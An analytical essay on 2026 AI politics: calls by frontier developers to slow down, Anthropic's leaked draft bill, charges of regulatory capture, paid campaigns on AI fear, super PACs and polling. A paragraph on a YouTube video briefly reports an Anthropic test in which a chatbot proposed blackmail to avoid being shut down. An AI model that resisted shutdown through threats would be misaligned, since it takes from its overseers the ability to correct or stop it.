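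On 28 July employees of the frontier developers warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

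The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much younger company that heavy regulation might hurt, also signed.

Rivals who agree to slow down together can be reacting to a shared danger or forming a cartel. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the first explanation in a comment on the letter, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to the others, and the danger remains. But members of a cartel also need everyone to join, so the request for coordination fits both explanations. Many signatories also probably own shares in their employers, so they would gain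 from a successful cartel.

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the general direction. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest developers, which seldom agree, all endorsed slower development within nine hours.

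Critics quickly questioned their motives. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive, Amodei, wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and promoting a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

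A slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. That would explain why Anthropic wanted one but not why OpenAI agreed, since by Karpf's account Anthropic was beating OpenAI. Perhaps OpenAI cared more about keeping newcomers out than about overtaking Anthropic. It might also have expected nothing to come of the proposal, in which case it had nothing to lose by agreeing.

### Anthropic's draft bill

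On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Until then, outsiders had to judge Anthropic mostly by its public statements, but the draft showed them what the company was asking for in private.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would have let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could have suspended a model.

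Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills required outside evaluators to assess developers' models, but Anthropic's let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic's draft also required a court to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

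Both bills would have overridden SB 53 and RAISE. Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would have given the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later. Hashim thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, such as security and the handling of models that escape containment. But he thought the draft read as if Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

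Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a more innocent account in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that congressional offices wanted to know what the company's published policy framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft translated that framework and did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He also said that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

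The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic's interests influenced its lobbying. In June Amodei said publicly that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but by October his company was privately offering Congress a draft that made blocking one very difficult. But the draft doesn't fit the accusation that Anthropic wants burdensome rules to crush start-ups, because its most criticised clauses would have protected every frontier developer from the government. Hashim traces those clauses to the Trump administration's targeting of Anthropic, which would give the company an ordinary reason to fear a regulator with wide discretion.

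### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down enough to develop it safely. He set out five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
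2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.
5. The law would moderate the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry.

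VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also called that day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. The same day, Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

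Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He also argued that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His argument is sound for any cost paid per model. If an assessment cost $1 million, a developer with three large models would pay $3 million, while a firm that adapted 200 small models for its clients would pay $200 million.

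But Amodei's principles apply to frontier models and frontier companies. A small custom model would be covered only if Congress defined "frontier" very broadly, or counted every adapted copy of a frontier model as a new one. The danger Sacks describes is real, but it lies in how legislators might draft the law, not in the proposal itself. Also, a company that trains a frontier model from scratch spends so much on computing that the cost of an audit is unlikely to decide whether it can compete.

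Some of the principles would burden Anthropic less than its rivals. It has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so the third would mainly require other companies to do the same. Outside the five principles, Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another's. Both would hinder companies that compete with Anthropic and place very little burden on Anthropic. There are also security arguments for both measures, so commercial interest and security concerns favour the same policies here.

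The power to block models would threaten Anthropic as much as anyone, because it trains some of the most capable ones. The waiting period would also affect it, since its models do a growing share of its research. How the rules changed its position relative to rivals would depend on their wording. If "much more capable" meant more capable than any model already in use, the leading company would have to wait while a company only catching up would not.

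Two forecasts suggest that the proposed wait would delay AI by only a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates are rough and depend on the same forecasting model, but if they are right, the burden is modest, which makes the proposal less impressive as a sacrifice and less useful for keeping rivals out.

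Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and postponed training its next model from November to January. Lifland estimates that the postponement alone would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. Still, Anthropic accepted some disadvantage without a law that bound its competitors. A company interested only in getting favourable rules would have no reason to do that, unless it wanted the good publicity.

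Amodei's position on state law and liability is stronger evidence against capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would ask for a federal law that stopped states from going further and shielded companies that complied from lawsuits. Anthropic's October draft did ask for limits on state law. Amodei may have held the November view all along, or the criticism may have changed the company's position.

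Motives are hardest to infer in the case of open-weight models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and alter, because few safeguards would remain. A law that exempted these models would leave that danger in place, but one that covered them would burden some of the frontier developers' cheapest competitors. A researcher who fears the danger and an executive who wants to hold back competitors could therefore both propose covering them.

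If AI companies were warning of danger to get rules that favour them, they had achieved little by December. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, and eleven weeks after his first essay Congress had passed nothing. This doesn't rule out that the companies wanted favourable rules, since they may have tried and failed to get them.

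Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, although Trump could veto it. The companies will then have to lobby for or against particular clauses. If Anthropic supports a law that gives the government strong power to block Anthropic's own models and lets states pass stricter rules, it will be much harder to argue that the company warns of danger to get favourable rules. The other developers would have to do more to answer that charge, because Altman and Hassabis have so far endorsed limits only in principle, and OpenAI and Google both opposed California's SB 1047 when it might have become law.

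## Paid campaigns to raise fear of AI and to calm it

David Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on philanthropists a year before he accused Dario Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He said a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as he called it, had bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Grants, election filings and advertisements provide a partial test of this claim. They also contain a good deal of information about the AI industry's own paid campaigns, which Sacks didn't mention.

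### What the billion dollars includes

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. Roytburg reports that Weiss-Blatt found hundreds of organisations promoting strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few donors in the Effective Altruism movement. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. By Weiss-Blatt's count, these donors have given more than $1 billion, and Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most.

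The $1 billion covers money spent to "study or mitigate" existential risk, so it includes research as well as advocacy. It would include a grant to a university laboratory to find out why a model deceives its users. Open Philanthropy has paid for safety research at AI companies, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, a grant that is hard to class as campaigning against AI. The total therefore doesn't measure how much the donors spent on changing public opinion.

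Roytburg gives no start or end date for the total. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes wealthy donors spending hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, mostly to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Their grants helped people get jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and government departments. If the donors spent $1 billion over ten years, they averaged $100 million a year on everything, including research. Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025. By April 2026 it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

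Money spent on elites can still reach the public, because reporters ask think tanks for quotes. Weiss-Blatt argues that the groups are not a grassroots movement but "a top down one". Matthew Adelstein, the student who defended the donors to Roytburg, answers that Weiss-Blatt's own map consists of hundreds of separate laboratories, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language without necessarily coordinating. He calls the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". Both may be right, since a few donors can fund hundreds of groups that never speak to one another. But shared funding matters even without coordination, because a group that depends on grants for reducing existential risk would find it awkward to conclude that the risk is tiny.

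Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential but also poses "unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. This answers the suggestion that the organization hates technology, but not Weiss-Blatt's point that only a few people fund the work.

### Paying for videos and reporters

More recently, campaigners have started paying to reach the public directly. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel across 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million.

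Other groups pay creators to make their own material. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a media programme and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to the application form. The Frame Fellowship spent eight weeks supporting about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about books. It required them to devote 60% of their output during that time to AI's effects on society.

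That rule lets the funder control the subject but not the conclusion. A video about automation at work counts as much as one about extinction, and one of the fellows, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI in relation to work. Choosing the subject still influences audiences, because people who hear about a danger more often may come to think it more likely. Funders also choose whom to support and can decline to renew their funding.

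Green's case shows that sponsorship doesn't always buy agreement. After making the paid episode, he said he takes several points of view seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His unsponsored interviews have included critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He and ControlAI both acknowledge the sponsorship, so viewers can take it into account.

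Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, gave a more worrying example at a Frame event. He had made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot proposed blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but many people who saw only the title would have thought that an AI had killed somebody. YouTube rewards such titles whether or not a donor is paying, so the exaggeration would continue without donors.

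Donors pay for journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in established newsrooms, pays them, and gives grants for reporting on AI. Open Philanthropy has helped fund it. Tarbell says funders have no say over what its journalists write, and editors at the host newsroom decide what to publish. Funders still affect how many reporters cover AI, because a newsroom that could not afford a specialist gets one free.

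Tarbell also publishes *Transformer*, whose editor, Shakeel Hashim, criticised Anthropic's draft bill in October as too weak. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so Hashim was not protecting the donors' investments. But a donor worried about AI would also think the bill too weak. His article is evidence that Tarbell's journalists are free to criticise companies, but weaker evidence that they are free to conclude that the danger is small.

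### Testing which fears move people

Some campaigners have tested which dangers are most likely to make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The research team wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

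They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Forcing people to choose avoids the common problem of respondents rating nearly everything highly.

Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times in all. Suppose people picked one of them as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times. A simple way to score it would be:

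score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

That message would score 700 ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. A message that people chose equally often as best and worst would score zero. The researchers then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote so that the sample resembled the country.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, and those about children also did very well, whichever of the three messages on the topic people saw. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most demographic groups, although 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six topics. One failed message, about an AI that made a good therapist "until it made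 me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the average for mental health.

The test ranks messages against one another, so a message about extinction could rank last and still make people more likely to act than no message at all. Participants also didn't have to take any action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who cared a great deal about jobs seldom connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

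Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to compare it with. The test measured only the ranking, so it can't show whether any of these explanations is correct.

A British trial had partly different results. In March 2026, researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm had the highest index score, at 100, while job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative to the highest, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated preference.

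The organisation behind the trial, Social Change Lab, studies social movements. Finding out which messages frighten people costs little compared with spreading them. The group has also asked donors for $52,750 to test messages about AI risk in Britain and the United States, with only $13,175 of that for recruiting participants.

Extinction ranked last in both countries, so that result is fairly convincing. The two studies' results on jobs differ, perhaps because Americans have weaker protection against dismissal, or because people respond differently when they read about a harm than when they choose between slogans. Environmental harm, which ranked first in Britain, was not among the six American themes.

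### Andrew Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain and now teaches and invests in AI, attacked this kind of testing in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He cited a large study by a UK group he did not name. By his account, messages about extinction largely failed, while those about warfare and the environment did better, which fits the Social Change Lab trial. He expected many more messages on the themes that had tested well.

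Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI. He thinks politicians, lobbyists and companies seeking regulatory capture then spread those messages, which leads to bad laws. He compares this with nuclear power, saying that oil companies spent years creating fear of it and that the resulting delay caused millions of early deaths from air pollution.

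Campaigners can reply that they are choosing which of their real worries to emphasize. A clean-air campaigner may care most about the climate but put a child with asthma on the poster because parents respond to asthma. If dirty air causes asthma and the proposed law would reduce it, the poster is not misleading. Companies similarly advertise a car's safety to parents and its speed to young men.

That reply works only if the proposed law would reduce the harm the poster warns about. A rule requiring companies to test models for loss of control would not help an illustrator who has lost her clients to an image generator. Ng judges a group by whether its position stays consistent or changes to whatever seems likely to sway the public.

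Trippenbach and colleagues give him some support. They believe extinction is a serious possibility, but recommend leading with jobs and children because extinction doesn't mobilise people. They want to create "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI risks in general. Their advice on child suicide is harder to defend. They explain that vivid stories make people think such deaths are more common than they may be, and then recommend the stories "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who followed that advice could use only true stories and still mislead people about the risk.

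But Ng goes too far if he means that groups choose these concerns only because they test well. Trippenbach and colleagues cite independent polls in which Americans already worried about jobs, and Ng himself calls job losses tragic and says harm to children deserves serious attention. He also has a stake in the argument, because rules that slow AI development could hurt the companies he invests in. In the same letter, he supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

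### The super PACs

The AI industry's political campaigns also choose messages for their effect on voters, and those messages often don't mention AI. Most of the campaigns' money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates. Two networks dominated AI-related election spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

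Public First complicates Sacks's story. It campaigns for AI safety, but its chief known funder is Anthropic, a frontier developer, and not a charitable foundation. The two networks are built in much the same way:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known funders | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Super PAC aimed at Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
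| Super PAC aimed at Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Election spending by July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores in New York | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

The July figures come from Citation Needed, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses White's data to report that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by the end of the campaign. That total doesn't separate the two networks. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

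The two sides were much further apart in the money they raised. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future has received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million. Koltai found that Public First Action passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. But Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its money on condition that nobody used it on elections. Both reports can be true if other donors supplied the election money, though voters can't check because Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors. The condition also has limited effect, because money for an organisation's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigning.

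Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often don't mention AI. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas its Republican arm promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The same donors funded both advertisements. Public First's committees also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite attitudes to Trump, again without mentioning AI.

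The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in the spring that super PACs linked to AI had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven candidates for Congress in Texas. The PACs used names that didn't mention AI, such as Jobs and Democracy. To find out who had paid, a viewer would have had to look up the committee and then its donors.

Even that might not reveal who made the advertisement. In May the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission about Leading the Future's two party arms. It alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware companies that registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

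An advertisement that never mentions AI is unlikely to change how much people fear it. The super PACs were trying to elect friendly legislators and deter others from opposing them. Their $79 million is strong evidence of who wants to write AI law, but it does little to explain how the public formed its views.

They also got poor value for money. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan reports that she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost his primary for Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks then became more cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers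 told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won races their candidates would have won anyway, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If $79 million could not reliably elect candidates, there is reason to doubt that smaller sums easily changed a whole country's beliefs, although frightening videos and election advertisements work differently.

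### Influencers who don't say who paid

Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, has tried to change opinion more directly. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic on 16 November 2026, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. He found at least two dozen AI campaigns over more than a year. Most of the posts didn't disclose a sponsor, but one was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI.

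Dowdell worked this out from the links to the articles. They usually passed through a tracking address that carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, and some of the final pages labelled the traffic "urban_legend". Urban Legend is a marketing firm that pays influencers for each click or other action, as its 2023 terms describe. An influencer who had posted more than 100 of the tracked links invited followers to sign up and become paid influencers too.

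The links are strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't show who paid it, and the firm declined to comment. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, for instance by defending its chip sales to China, but that doesn't prove Nvidia paid for them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises AI companies, publishes Model Republic, so Dowdell's interpretation deserves the same caution as the industry's. But he has put the data online, and anyone can follow the links.

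The campaigns didn't all serve the same companies. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", even though OpenAI's president helps fund the network that includes Build American AI. Others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors and that Model Republic links to Sacks. If that link is right, Sacks, who blames "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI, has ties to a group whose adviser's articles were promoted by a paid campaign. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

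The undisclosed posts are worse in one respect than the SciShow episode ControlAI paid for, because readers don't know there is a sponsor to allow for. A reader who sees dozens of apparently independent people recommend the same view of chip exports may reasonably take their agreement as evidence, when they may all have been working for one client.

### Whether the money created the fear

Grants, sponsorships and election filings prove that both sides paid for organised persuasion. To show that donors created the public's fear, Sacks would also need evidence that the campaigns they funded made people afraid.

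The timing is weak evidence for his argument. For most of the decade the donors paid to convince officials and researchers, and their best-known message, about extinction, came last in both tests. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public statement on the risk in 2023, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The parents of one of them, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI that month.

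Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in saying that the old campaigns failed, because they are offering a new one. Their evidence also ends in late 2025, before the alarm of September 2026 and much of the work with creators. Sacks's charge could become truer as campaigners adopt the themes that tested well.

But those themes tested well because people already cared about them. In June 2025, 57% of people in the five countries Seismic surveyed were worried about AI's effect on jobs, and campaigners who now talk about jobs are partly repeating what the public told them. A worker who fears for her job at the end of 2026 may have watched a sponsored video, seen a colleague lose work to AI, or both. Records of who paid for the video can't show how much each contributed to her fear.

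## What the public fears and what moves its opinion

Pollsters were asking Americans about AI before ChatGPT existed, so their data can show when the fear grew and among whom. Most Americans now expect AI to lead to job losses, and most see at least some risk that it will escape control or endanger humanity. General concern rose fastest in 2023, before campaigners and AI companies spent much to persuade the public.

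### Fear for jobs

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Nearly all of that rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%.

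Americans increasingly expect AI to reduce jobs. In 2024, 64% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. That share rose to 71% in June 2026, when only 5% expected more jobs. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a similar survey by Gallup and Bentley University, found that 79% of Americans in 2026 expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Pew's figure may be lower, even though its question covers twice as long a period, because Pew lets people answer that they are not sure, and 14% did.

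Neither pollster asks how many jobs people expect to disappear. Someone who expects a 2% drop in jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects a 50% drop, so the 79% figure can't be read as the share of Americans who expect mass unemployment.

A British survey of about 2,000 people in April 2026 came closer to measuring how bad people think the effects of AI will be. Duffy, Simperl and Cohen (2026), in *AI and the future of work*, found that six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Half thought its effect would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest.

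People worry less about their own jobs than about everyone's. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 30% of employed Americans said in March 2026 that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21% in April 2025 and 24% in May 2023. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) reports a higher figure for a question that included relatives, with 53% of 4,531 adults surveyed in June fearing that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. A parent with a secure job could answer yes because of a daughter about to leave college.

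This gap is what we would expect from people who think clearly about moderate job losses. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten would keep theirs, so most people could correctly expect fewer jobs without expecting to lose their own. The gap could also mean that people learn to fear AI from the news rather than from their own lives.

### Fear of losing control

Poll answers about AI escaping control or destroying humanity depend heavily on the wording. In October 2025, 63% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in June 2026 thought it likely that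 AI would make humanity extinct.

Two polls in September 2026 produced much higher figures. *Politico* commissioned one from Public First, a London polling company with the same name as the American political network that Anthropic funds. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of the 2,064 adults polled thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, at the end of the month, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

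Differences in the polls' questions could explain the apparent near-tripling of extinction fears over the summer. A woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity could tell Jain's pollsters that extinction is unlikely, *Politico*'s that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac's that she is somewhat concerned, all without changing her mind.

Some poll questions about "control" concern people's control over their own lives rather than human control of AI. In June 2026 Verasight, a polling company, found that 48% of 1,690 adults worried about losing control over decisions that affect their lives because of AI. A man who thinks a computer unfairly rejected his loan application could agree with that without having heard of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in 2025 that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant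 harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards could agree with that too.

When pollsters make people choose between AI risks, loss of control usually comes second. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters also lean towards seeing economic disruption as a greater worry than AI falling out of human control.

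The fear of extinction also has low salience, meaning few people rank it among the most important problems. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but didn't name AI in their top two. This could be reasonable if they thought the danger was distant or that voting could do nothing about it.

### Why some polls show worry falling

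The Foundation for American Innovation also found that the share of people who say AI worries them had fallen over three years, to around 40%. But in Fox News polling, the share of registered voters concerned about AI rose from 56% in 2023 to 66% in 2026, and Reuters reports that the share of adults worried about its increased use rose from 68% to 73% over the same years.

Pollsters ask different questions about AI, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may no longer feel worried by AI but still say that its wider use concerns her. The starting year also matters, because 2023 was a year of unusual alarm. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Opinion has therefore barely changed since 2023 but has soured sharply since 2025. Responses to Pew's main question show neither the fall nor the later rise, so a year or two of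 change in one pollster's results can't support much of an argument.

### What could have caused the rise

Pew's results by age are more informative than its national total. The table gives the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
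| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern jumped in every age group by 2023. Since 2024 it has risen 16 points among adults under 30 and fallen 9 points among those aged 50 to 64, but neither change is visible in the national figure. Any explanation of the fear has to account for both the sudden general rise and the slower rise among young adults.

If campaigns caused the fear, it should have grown as campaigners reached more people. The timing in 2023 partly fits, because the open letter calling for a pause came out that March and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May. But ChatGPT reached a huge audience in the same months. The campaigners' sponsored videos came mostly in 2025 and 2026, when Pew's national figure rose only two points. Young adults watch more online video than their parents, so sponsored creators may have added to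 their concern. It's harder to see how a national campaign would have left people in their fifties less concerned than before.

Using AI could make people more or less worried about it, and the effect should be strongest among those who use it most. Rutgers-led surveys reported in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. General concern barely changed over that period. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the heaviest users are more optimistic, but this may be because optimists use AI more. Reuters reports that half of college graduates use AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees, yet the two groups are about equally worried about their households' jobs.

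Using a chatbot is also different from competing with one for work. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. This is the age group looking for entry-level work, though it would take employment data to show whether AI has made that work scarcer. McClain and Park report that most adults under 30 use chatbots but are as likely to say the tools hurt their creativity as help it. So young people have reasons to turn against AI that don't come from campaigners.

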